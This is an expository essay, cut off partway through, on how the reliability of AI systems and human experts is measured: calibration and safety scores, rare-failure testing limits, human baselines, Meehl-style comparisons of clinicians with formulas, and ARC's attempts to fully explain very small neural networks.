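Calibration compares stated confidence with results. Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share it got right. With *n* answers in a group and *N* in total,

calibration = 1 − Σ (*n*/*N*) × |share right − average confidence|

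A radiologist who says "70 per cent" about every scan and is right about 70 per cent of them is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help decide which scans a colleague should check. That requires good discrimination, which is measured by the probability that she was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one.

The Brier score covers both. It is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The radiologist who always says 70 per cent scores 0.79. A colleague who is right just as often, but says 95 per cent when right and 30 per cent when wrong, scores 0.97.

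For safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply how often a system breaks a rule by how serious the breaches are:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

One proposed safety score counts a minor violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a grave one as 1. The overall reliability score excludes safety because averaging it with other qualities could hide rare disasters, but the safety score is itself an average. A system that commits a minor violation in 4 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a grave violation in 1 per cent. A hospital choosing between the two systems would need to see frequency and severity separately.

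### What researchers have found so far

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. They ran each model on each task five times and, where they could, switched off the deliberate randomness in how models choose words.

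Accuracy rose considerably over those two years, but reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Most models handled technical faults well, such as a tool that stopped responding, but several did worse with a harmless rewording of their instructions.

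Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the latest models. The newest models broke fewer rules, and most of their violations were minor or moderate. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. These safety results depend on another language model's judgement of what counts as a violation, which Rabanser and colleagues list as a limitation.

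A later experiment partly contradicts this. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on CORE-Bench, where the task is to rerun a scientific paper's code and reproduce its results. In this small sample, the more accurate agents were also more consistent. This is partly arithmetic, because a success rate near 100 per cent leaves little room for inconsistency. A system with an average success rate of 93 per cent cannot score below (1.86 − 1)² = 0.74 on outcome consistency, whereas one with a rate of 60 per cent can score as low as 0.04.

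The agents succeeded on 93 per cent of runs but reported an average confidence of only 32.1 per cent, which puts calibration across all runs at 0.39 or lower. Raising every confidence figure would fix much of that, but it wouldn't improve discrimination, because none of the agents seemed to do better than chance at telling its successes from its failures.

All these systems are opaque, so the results are not evidence about fully understood ones. They do show that greater accuracy does not reliably improve the other qualities, which a study that measured only accuracy could easily miss.

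### Failures too rare to test for

Some failures are so rare that none of these scores would pick them up. Suppose a system fails on each case with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

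If a hospital's software makes no dangerous mistakes on 1,000 scans, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of such mistakes is below about 3 in 1,000. To be equally confident that the rate is below about 3 in a million, it would need a million scans without a dangerous mistake.

The same reasoning applies to a machine that runs continuously. Civil aircraft must meet a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this at 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is some 340,000 years for one machine or 34 years for 10,000 of them. The target is not absurdly strict, since Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in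 30 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA by calculating how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure. If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the expected wait is ten billion hours, or 114 years even with 10,000 copies running at once.

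The method remains impractical even if programmers fix bugs along the way. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on how the failure rates of six programs fell as programmers removed bugs. For one program, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini asked instead what a person should believe after watching a system run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. For someone who starts with no opinion about the system, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

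*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is even, and the chance of another million is about 1 in 1,000. Anyone who wants to be more confident without testing for longer has to start with strong beliefs about the system, and Littlewood and Strigini insist that those beliefs need a scientific foundation.

A full understanding of a system could give engineers good reason to expect few failures before testing began, but they would also need to know that their understanding was correct. Mathematical proofs face a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini thought better techniques could greatly reduce errors in the proofs themselves, but they were less hopeful about closing the gap between a specification and real conditions.

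A good track record provides only limited assurance. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a way of developing software has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, someone with no prior opinion should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By the same formula, a method of explaining neural networks that had correctly explained ten networks out of ten would have an 11/12 chance of correctly explaining the next. The remaining 1/12 chance of a wrong explanation is very large compared with a target of one failure in a billion hours.

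Understanding an algorithm could help more with repairs. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repaired program except to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. If engineers could show exactly which cases a repair affected, they could still rely on their earlier evidence about all the others.

These limits are less severe for programs that make occasional decisions. Butler and Finelli noted that testers can check a system quickly if each test takes much less time than the gap between real inputs. If software receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before a failure falls from over a million years to 16 days. A loan or bail program is much more like this software than like a flight controller.

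But somebody still has to know the right answer to each test case. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests practical, but confidence was then limited by whether people could trust the simulation and the program that marked the answers. For loans and bail, the right answer depends on what the person later does, which takes months or years to find out and never becomes known for a defendant who stays in jail. Some researchers hope to avoid the wait by estimating rare failures from a network's weights. The 3/*n* rule also assumes that failures are independent, but many errors from one system can share a cause.

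Ordinary errors are much easier to study than very rare failures. If radiologists misread several scans in 100, a few thousand scans are enough to show whether software does better. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk. Extremely low failure rates matter more for Hill's worry that a machine might do something disastrous that no person would.

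### Measuring the people

Comparisons between AI and people often measure human performance carelessly. Claims of "super-human" performance often rest on human baselines, which are measurements of how people perform on the tasks used to test AI models. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used a checklist to review 115 such baselines for general-purpose models in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure the difference between people and machines properly.

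The basic facts a study should report are simple. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models, lists the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. It also includes any differences between the human and AI tests, and the reason if there was no human test.

The choice of people to compare with an algorithm depends on the claim being tested. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because they want to compare AI with human abilities in general. A hospital choosing between software and radiologists needs to test the software against radiologists, preferably those who would otherwise read the scans. It can still report the share of people the software outperforms, as Burnell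 and colleagues propose, because software that beats the median radiologist might be worse than those a good hospital employs.

Burnell and colleagues also want people to have the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine. This is reasonable for comparing skill, but it can put experts at a disadvantage. A judge who usually hears from both lawyers would have to decide from the ten facts that the software receives. A poor result may be weak evidence of how well she decides in court. A study could run both comparisons, one with identical information and one with the judge and the software each working as usual. The difference between the two would show how much the extra information helps or harms the judge's decisions.

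In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguished between performance, which is what somebody does on a test, and competence, which is what they are able to do. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) summarises his point that the way researchers give a task to people and to machines can hide the competence of either. For example, a radiologist might miss a tumour only because the researchers shrank the scan to the size their software accepts, and that mistake shouldn't count against her.

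Reliability is mostly about how people perform, rather than what they can do at their best. If a radiologist misses a tumour because she is at the end of a night shift, it doesn't help the patient that she could have found it in the morning. A study should count that mistake if night shifts are part of her job. The test conditions therefore have to match the working conditions, including time pressure, tiredness and what the person stands to lose by being wrong. Paying people to answer questions online does not recreate a judge's reasons for taking care.

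A faulty answer key can also make people look unreliable. Ying and colleagues asked 117 people to answer questions from nine AI benchmarks, most of them about social situations, morality or humour. On average, they agreed with the official answer only 69.7 per cent of the time. On one benchmark about whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. One remark was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." Its official label was "unsupportive", but people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average.

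Tasks that are more technical have the same problem. Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks in the hard version of CORE-Bench. When the answer key is wrong, a system that is confident in the right answer looks overconfident, and an expert who disagrees with the key looks mistaken.

Researchers also need to decide whose consistency they are measuring. If nine out of ten judges would always decide a certain case correctly and the tenth would always decide it wrongly, each would score 1 for outcome consistency when retested on that case. But a defendant who gets one of the ten at random has a 0.9 chance of a correct decision, which gives a score of 0.64. Retesting each judge separately would miss this noise between judges, which replacing all ten with one program would remove.

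Courts and hospitals also correct some of their own mistakes. If judges wrongly decide 10 cases in 100 and appeals correct half of those errors, the court system's final error rate is 5 per cent, provided that appeals never overturn a correct decision. A program with an error rate of 7 per cent would be more accurate than the individual judges but less accurate than the court system. It might be more accurate than both if people could appeal against its decisions. A fair study would allow the same chance of review for both the program's decisions and the judges', or make clear that it compared a program alone with a whole institution.

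### Finding out what understanding adds

Even a careful comparison between radiologists and fully understood software would not show how much the understanding contributed. If the software did better, the reason might be that it never gets tired, which is just as true of an opaque system. Researchers would also need to compare two equally skilled teams of engineers running the same software, one with a full account of how it works and one without. Any difference between the teams in choosing when to rely on the software, or in repairing it, would be due to the account.

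The twelve metrics would not capture all of that difference. Predictability, as Rabanser and colleagues define it, concerns the system's confidence in its own answers, whereas the case for understanding an algorithm is that people could foresee its failures. They also leave out maintainability, which includes how easily people can modify a system, because they regard it as a matter of infrastructure rather than agent behaviour. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability to their four dimensions, for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. Neither addition quite covers whether a repair does what the engineers predicted.

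With this many measurements, a single overall score would hide too much. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping the results separate and setting a minimum for each one before testing starts, so that nobody can choose the standard after seeing the scores. A study of the whole claim should report at least:

- accuracy and outcome consistency side by side, with the number of cases and repeats, for the system and for the people;
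- the excess for each change that should not matter, such as wording or the order of the facts;
- calibration and discrimination, for both sides;
- how often harmful errors happened and how serious they were, with the 3/*n* bound for any kind that never occurred;
- how well people with the account predicted the system's answers to new cases, compared with people who had only seen its past answers;
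- whether each repair removed the fault, and what else it changed;
- the same scores after a year of use, and on cases from somewhere else;
- who the experts were, what information, time, tools and incentives they had, and whether their decisions were open to review.

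## Experiments that set human judgement against simple formulas

Researchers have compared people with formulas since the 1920s, and most have measured only accuracy. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl brought these scattered comparisons together by asking whether a person or a formula is right more often when both have the same information. For example, a psychiatrist and a formula might use the same files to predict which depressed patients would attempt suicide if sent home.

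*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) sets out Meehl's conditions for comparing a clinician's judgement with a formula. The outcome must come from a short list, such as yes or no, the case data must be machine-readable, and the clinician must have all the information the formula uses. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

Meehl also separated collecting facts from combining them. A clinician can interview a client, rate her impression of the suicide risk as a number and enter that number into a formula, an example from a later review by Aegisdottir and colleagues (2006). The formula then replaces only the last step, weighing the facts and making a prediction. He called this step clinical if a person did it informally, in their head, and mechanical if it followed a fixed procedure that anyone could repeat.

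In the earliest comparison, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about men on parole from Illinois prisons, such as their age and whether they had held a job, and counted how many were favourable for each man. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

Prison psychiatrists also made predictions, and accounts of their accuracy differ slightly. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were a little better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. In Recht's figures, the count was at least as good as the psychiatrists at both, and one psychiatrist equalled it on failures. In both accounts, the psychiatrists made no prediction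 for some men, while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

In a 1943 study, counsellors and a formula each predicted the grades of new college students. The formula used only an aptitude test score and the student's school grades. The counsellors had both of these, plus further tests, a personality inventory, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

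The largest gap among these early studies was in predicting the outcome of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia. A 1941 scale added up 30 ratings, many of them vague clinical impressions, using weights its designer chose by judgement. Across 343 patients in five outcome categories, the scale was right about 81 per cent of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45 per cent. Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's earlier predictions influenced how they rated the outcomes, which would have made those predictions look more accurate than they were.

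### 136 studies

Meehl had found about 20 such studies by 1954. He scored one for the clinicians, but its statistics later turned out to be inflated, so clinicians did not clearly beat the formula in any of them. In 2000, William Grove and four colleagues published a much larger review, a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of many studies. Grove and Meehl had already described its methods and main results in 1996.

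Grove and colleagues looked for every study in English since the 1920s that compared a human prediction with a mechanical one on a question about health or human behaviour. They found 136 studies with 617 comparisons. The tasks included diagnosing illness, predicting parole violations, forecasting success in a job and spotting firms about to go bankrupt. Some judges had no relevant experience and others were medical specialists. The mechanical methods ranged from a cut-off on a single test score to early pattern-recognition programs.

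The review excluded studies in which the clinicians and the formula predicted different cases, because one side might have had easier ones, and studies in which each side had information the other lacked. In most of the remaining studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more. The formula never had more information than the clinicians, so if the clinicians predicted less accurately, it was not because they had less information.

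For each study, Grove and colleagues took the median difference in accuracy between the two methods. They counted a study as a clear win only if that difference was at least about as large as the gap between getting 50 and 60 per cent of predictions right.

| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical method clearly better | 64 | 47% |
| About equal | 64 | 47% |
| Clinicians clearly better | 8 | 6% |

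On average, the mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate. Grove and Meehl called this literature "almost 100% consistent", which overstates the agreement, since nearly half the studies were ties. But when the two methods are equally accurate, the formula is still preferable if equal treatment matters, and it is usually cheaper.

Grove and colleagues had hoped to find the areas in which clinicians do better than formulas. Clinicians did better in eight of the 136 studies, but these had no obvious feature in common, such as field or profession. Experience and amount of training made little difference to how well people did against the formula. Grove and Meehl attributed the eight exceptions to chance combined with the clinicians' extra information. That is plausible for so few studies, although Meehl was not a neutral judge.

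The type of formula made some difference, and weighted sums with weights fitted to data did best. When Grove and colleagues set aside one very large study, formulas in which one fact changes the importance of another did only about two percentage points better than simpler ones.

The later meta-analysis by Aegisdottir and colleagues gave similar results. Recht reports that 52 per cent of its 48 predictions favoured statistical methods, 38 per cent were about equal and 10 per cent favoured clinicians.

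### Medical diagnosis is less one-sided

Doctors have done better against formulas when diagnosing patients in front of them. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots, broken ankles and appendicitis. A diagnostic prediction rule combines signs and test results into a score or a recommendation. Each study tested its rule on patients other than those used to build it, and compared it with doctors' judgement of the same patients.

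The review used two measures, the share of patients whom each method cleared of the disease and the share of cleared patients who had it after all. A good method clears many patients and misses few cases. In 41 comparisons between a rule and a doctor's unaided judgement, the results were:

| Cases missed by the rule | Comparisons | Patients cleared by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than the doctors | 2 | Fewer in both |
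| About the same | 33 | More in 7, about the same in 16, fewer in 10 |
| More than the doctors | 6 | More in 2, about the same in 3, fewer in 1 |

No rule did better than the doctors on both measures. The rules did better on one measure and no worse on the other in 7 comparisons, and the doctors did so in 14.

Sanders and colleagues think most of these differences reflect the threshold each side used to separate sick patients from healthy ones. Suppose a doctor and a rule rank patients equally well by their risk of a clot. If the rule clears everyone below 5 per cent and the doctor clears everyone below 15 per cent, the rule will miss fewer clots but send more healthy people for scans. Which is preferable depends on how much worse a missed clot is than an unnecessary scan. Grove's method of reducing each study to one accuracy figure can hide this difference in thresholds.

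The studies were not very strong. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects, and the biases did not all favour the same side. Researchers applying a rule to old records may often have known the diagnosis already, which would favour the rule. In the studies of ankles and sore throats, doctors probably knew every patient would get an X-ray or a throat swab anyway, so they could clear people more freely than usual. In a French randomised trial of the leading ankle rule in real use, 79 per cent of patients had X-rays under the rule, compared with 99.6 per cent when emergency doctors decided for themselves.

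Many of the doctors had also filled in a structured form listing the relevant signs before giving their opinion. This may have made their judgements more accurate, and closer to the rule's results, than those of doctors working as usual.

### Why a copy can beat the original

Recht argues that Meehl's conditions almost guarantee a win for statistics. Take everyone whose file contains exactly the same facts, and let *q* be the share of them for whom the outcome happens. If a forecaster gives each of them the probability *p*, the average squared error is

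*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term is the same for every forecaster. The first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the best forecast from the file is the past rate for people like this one, provided the rate stays the same.

Suppose that 70 in 100 loan applicants with identical files repay. A table of past rates gives each of them a 70 per cent chance of repaying, for a mean squared error of 0.21. A loan officer gives half of them 50 per cent and half 90 per cent, depending on her mood. Her average forecast is right, but her error is 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, and the extra 0.04 is all noise. She could beat the table only if she gave the higher figure more often to the people who would repay, which would mean that she knew something the file left out.

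The argument assumes that somebody knows *q* or can estimate it well. A formula built on too few cases, or on useless facts, can be less accurate than a person. This is one reason to test the result with experiments as well as derive it with algebra.

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested the point about noise in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). He built formulas to predict each clinician's diagnoses, rather than the patients' true diagnoses, from the facts the clinician had used. He then checked the clinicians and their models against the correct diagnoses. The models were generally more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, even when Goldberg built them from a small set of cases and tested both on new ones.

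For example, a recruiter judges candidates by adding a test score to an interview score. One of two candidates totals one point more than the other. But the recruiter's mood adds −1, 0 or +1 to each total with equal probability, and she tosses a coin if the totals are then equal. Of the nine possible combinations of mood, the candidate with the higher scores stays ahead in six, ties in two and falls behind in one, so the recruiter picks that candidate 7 times in 9.

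If the candidate with the higher scores turns out to be the better employee 70 per cent of the time, a formula that adds the same two scores is also right 70 per cent of the time. The recruiter is right only 7/9 × 0.7 + 2/9 × 0.3 of the time, or 61 per cent. The formula uses her weights and no information that she lacks, so the whole nine-point gain comes from removing the effect of her mood.

Psychologists write the general case as the lens model equation, which Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, give as

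*r* = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √((1 − *R*ₑ²)(1 − *R*ₛ²))

Here *r* is the correlation between a person's judgements and the outcomes. *R*ₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the facts predicts the outcome, and *R*ₛ is how closely the person's judgements follow a weighted sum of their own. *G* is how well the person's weighted sum agrees with the best one. *C* is positive if the part of the person's judgement that no weighted sum explains helps to predict the outcome.

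A judge with *R*ₑ = 0.6, *G* = 0.9, *R*ₛ = 0.7 and *C* = 0 would make judgements that correlate with outcomes at 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38. A Goldberg-style model of her uses the same weights with perfect consistency, so *R*ₛ becomes 1 and the correlation rises to 0.54. Replacing her weights with the best ones raises it only to 0.6. To beat the model, she would need a *C* above about 0.28, but Yu and Kuncel report that earlier research found very little of this extra knowledge.

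A low *R*ₛ could come from a person following a complicated rule quite consistently, rather than from noise. But if the rule were a good one, *C* would be high.

Goldberg's result has a modern parallel. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, notes that when Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict judges' bail decisions, the model did better at reducing crime than the judges.

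### Random weights

If formulas beat experts mainly because they are consistent, even a badly chosen formula might beat an expert. Robyn Dawes tested this idea in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972). He coded each fact so that a higher value pointed to a better outcome, then chose the weights at random. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan repeated the exercise in 1974 with five prediction tasks. Yu and Kuncel report that random positive weights on average equalled or beat the human judges in all five.

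An even simpler formula gives every factor equal weight. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) discusses using equal weights to decide which bullet the Denver police should use.

Weights matter so little because useful facts tend to go together. Suppose two test scores, on the same scale, have a correlation of 0.5. One employer adds them up, and another counts the first score three times as heavily as the second. The correlation between the two totals is

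(3 + 1 + 0.5 × 4) / √(3 × 13) ≈ 0.96

so the employers would rank most candidates in nearly the same order. Reversing the sign of a weight would do far more damage, since better scores would then count against a candidate. Somebody still has to know which facts matter and in which direction they point.

Dawes and Corrigan reported only the average result for random weights. Yu and Kuncel looked at the whole range of results, using records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed the candidates through interviews, group discussions, tests and office exercises. They rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then gave an overall rating. The consulting firm that supplied the records stayed anonymous because the results were unfavourable to it.

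Yu and Kuncel tried to predict how supervisors later rated each candidate's work. In one simulation, a computer drew seven random weights between 0 and 0.5, applied the same weights to every candidate, and repeated this 10,000 times. In a second simulation, the computer drew new weights for each candidate. The table gives the correlations with later job performance.

| Way of combining the seven ratings | Company A (231 candidates) | Company B, 1980–88 (195) | Company B, 1989–99 (421) |
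|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall judgement | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same random weights for everyone (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Random weights that were the same for every candidate beat the psychologists in 77 per cent of draws at Company A and in every draw in both Company B samples. At Company B the psychologists did hardly better than weights that changed at random from one candidate to the next. Yu and Kuncel report that these changing weights beat the psychologists in only 8.5 per cent of draws in the earlier Company B sample, which is puzzling because the psychologists and the changing weights had the same average.

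The psychologists contributed useful information, because every formula in the table used their ratings of the seven qualities. They were much better at rating a quality such as leadership than at combining the seven ratings into one. At Company A, the difference between the experts and random weights was tiny. The best-fitting weights look better than they would in practice, since Yu and Kuncel fitted them to the same candidates they tested them on. Even a correlation of 0.40 explains only 16 per cent of the variation in performance, so a consistent formula could still be wrong about many people.

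These results make it hard to attribute the gain to understanding. A formula with random weights beat the experts, and although a reader can check every step of that formula, there is no reason behind its weights.

### How noisy experts are

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, recommends that organisations measure inconsistency with a noise audit, in which many of their professionals judge the same cases separately. The 55 per cent figure for the insurance underwriters is the typical gap between two underwriters' premiums for the same case, as a share of their average. If one asks for $7,250 and the other for $12,750, the gap is $5,500, or 55 per cent of the $10,000 average. A customer's premium therefore depended heavily on which underwriter handled the file.

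Sending every file to the same underwriter would remove the differences between people, but that underwriter might still judge the same file differently on different occasions. This inconsistency can be large. When pathologists rated the same biopsies twice, their two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.63.

That figure limits how accurate a pathologist's ratings can be. If each rating consists of a stable opinion plus independent noise, noise makes up 37 per cent of the variation in the ratings. A single rating can then correlate with the true state of the biopsy at no more than √0.63, or about 0.79, even if the stable opinion is perfect. Averaging two ratings raises the stable share of the variation to 2 × 0.63 / 1.63, or 0.77, and the limit to 0.88.

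Averaging several experts' ratings therefore gives some of a formula's consistency without using one, which is why Yu and Kuncel recommend it. They also suggest that experts choose their own weights and have a program apply them, which would give each expert the benefit of Goldberg's model. Neither method would correct an error that all the experts share.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges. The cases were assigned at random, so no judge should have received systematically stronger cases than another, and differences in the cases can't explain much of the gap.

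### Lay people against a risk score

One well-known experiment seems to go against the pattern. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked people recruited online to read short descriptions of defendants and predict whether each would offend again. These people had no legal training, but their predictions were about as accurate as those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some American courts use.

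Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the design of the experiment probably explains this. Participants learned after each prediction whether it was right. That could teach them how common reoffending was and which facts to focus on, much as training does for a formula. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020) found that people were considerably less accurate without immediate feedback. Judges deciding on bail do not get such feedback.

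The descriptions also contained only a few relevant facts, set out in the same way each time. A real judge has to consider police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner, which mix useful information with noise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore think such experiments give people an unrealistic advantage, although leaving out the useful details could equally make judges look worse than they are.

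Even if people really did as well as COMPAS, that would not show that they can match advanced AI. Its maker discloses little about how it works, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. Defendants can't tell how COMPAS works mainly because the formula is secret, and an outsider who had it might well be able to follow it.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to formulas. In his example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will predict that he will stay at home, but the table does not account for broken legs, so it still gives a 90 per cent chance that he will go.

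Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice such facts, but said somebody should count how often they are right when they overrule the table. When a clinician feels surer than usual about a case, her confidence deserves weight only if she has been right more often than the table in such cases.

The arithmetic is less favourable to human insight than the story suggests. Suppose a formula for a yes-or-no question is right 80 per cent of the time in ordinary cases and always wrong when there is a broken leg. Overruling it gains one right answer when the broken leg is real, but loses an average of 0.6 right answers in an ordinary case, where the chance of being right falls from 80 to 20 per cent. A clinician improves on the formula only if more than three in eight of the broken legs she identifies are real. If she finds two real ones in 100 cases and imagines another ten, she gains two right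 answers and loses six on average.

The evidence suggests that people often think they have found a decisive fact that a formula missed when they haven't. In most of Grove's 136 studies, clinicians had information that the formula lacked, yet they clearly outperformed it in only eight of the 136. The counsellors who interviewed students also had the chance to spot something unusual. Yu and Kuncel's psychologists may have seen CVs and met the candidates too, yet simple sums of their own ratings did better than they did. Yu and Kuncel give two reasons. Decisive facts are rare by definition, so there are more opportunities for mistakes than for insight. Red flags also make compelling stories, which tempt people to see them where they don't exist and to neglect duller information.

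This evidence is about averages, and some people may be better than others at knowing when to step in. A minority of American judges, for example, seem to improve on risk scores when they override them. Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally. If a doctor overruled a formula twelve times, and ten were false alarms that each led to an unnecessary blood test while two each saved a life, she should keep overruling it even though doing so lowers her accuracy.

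A readable formula could help here in a way that none of these experiments measured. Anyone who reads a five-term formula can see that no term covers broken legs. A hospital could then list the missing facts that matter most, tell staff to overrule the formula only for those, and check each exception against later results. With an opaque system, staff would have more trouble telling which facts it already uses, so they might adjust for the same fact twice.

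### From short formulas to learned systems

Most of the formulas in these experiments were short enough to work out by hand. Burgess's count had 21 items, the electroshock scale had 30, and the formula for college grades had two. These formulas are far simpler than modern neural networks. The experiments are good evidence that a consistent rule can treat like cases more equally than people do, and often predict at least as well, but they don't directly show that understanding a large network would have the same effect.

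Most of these experiments also did not measure whether a formula stays accurate over time. Recht warns that medical risk scores can go unchanged for decades even though they stop working well within years, whereas technology companies constantly retrain their systems.

The simplicity of these formulas also sacrificed little accuracy, because the tasks suited simple methods. Evidence is mixed on whether machine learning beats older formulas at predicting crime from a few facts, such as age and previous offences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that complicated models offer the largest gains with images, sound and text, where the useful patterns may involve thousands of inputs. Nobody has a short formula for those tasks that a person could follow.

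## Small neural networks that researchers have tried to understand completely

The closest evidence of what it would take to understand a neural network comes from researchers who train very small networks on simple tasks and then try to explain everything those networks do. Formulas that people can work out on paper can't provide that evidence.

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC also put a lot of work into a network with 432 weights but did not manage to explain it.

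### A test for full understanding

Researchers disagree about what counts as explaining a network. According to ARC, an explanation should let someone work out the network's accuracy from its weights, without testing it on examples. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate. Such an estimate can be very crude. For example, someone who knows only that a network has to choose one of ten numbers could estimate its accuracy at 10 per cent.

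Researchers can judge a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy by comparing it with sampling, which means running the network on random inputs. With the same amount of computing, the mechanistic estimate should come at least as close to the true accuracy as sampling does.

ARC's stricter test, surprise accounting, measures how much the explanation leaves to luck. If something had a probability *p* of turning out as it did by chance, its surprise in bits is

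surprise = log₂(1/*p*)

A fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit of surprise, and ten heads in a row carry 10 bits. ARC adds up the surprise of every fact about the weights that the explanation relies on. It then adds any surprise that someone who knows the explanation would still feel at the network's accuracy.

Training selects good networks from a huge number of possible ones, so even a full explanation can leave some surprise. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, amounts to 10 bits of selection. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total surprise is no greater than the selection that training applied. Any surprise beyond that would be a coincidence that a better explanation should remove.

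### Three networks that find the second-largest number

ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers, one at a time, and pick the position of the second largest. For the list 4, 9, 7, the right answer is the third position.

Each network has a small memory *h*, which is a list of numbers that all start at zero. Each number in the memory belongs to one neuron. When the network reads a new number *x*, it updates the memory:

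new *h* = ReLU(*A* *h* + *b* *x*)

Here *A* and *b* are weights, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. After the network reads the last number, a third set of weights turns the memory into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is its answer.

The smallest network has two neurons and 10 weights. Its input is two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, so the second largest is the smaller one. On random numbers from a bell curve, it is wrong on about one in 13,000 pairs.

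ARC derived this error rate from the weights. Because ReLU either passes a number on or replaces it with zero, the network computes a different weighted sum depending on which neurons are active. This divides all possible pairs into six regions. In each region, the score for the second position minus the score for the first is

*a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁

where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive. The network is right if this difference is positive when *x*₀ is larger and negative when *x*₁ is larger. In four of the regions, the relative sizes of *a*₀ and *a*₁ guarantee this. In the other two, *a*₀ and *a*₁ would have to be exactly equal, and training made them equal only to within about 1 part in 2,048.

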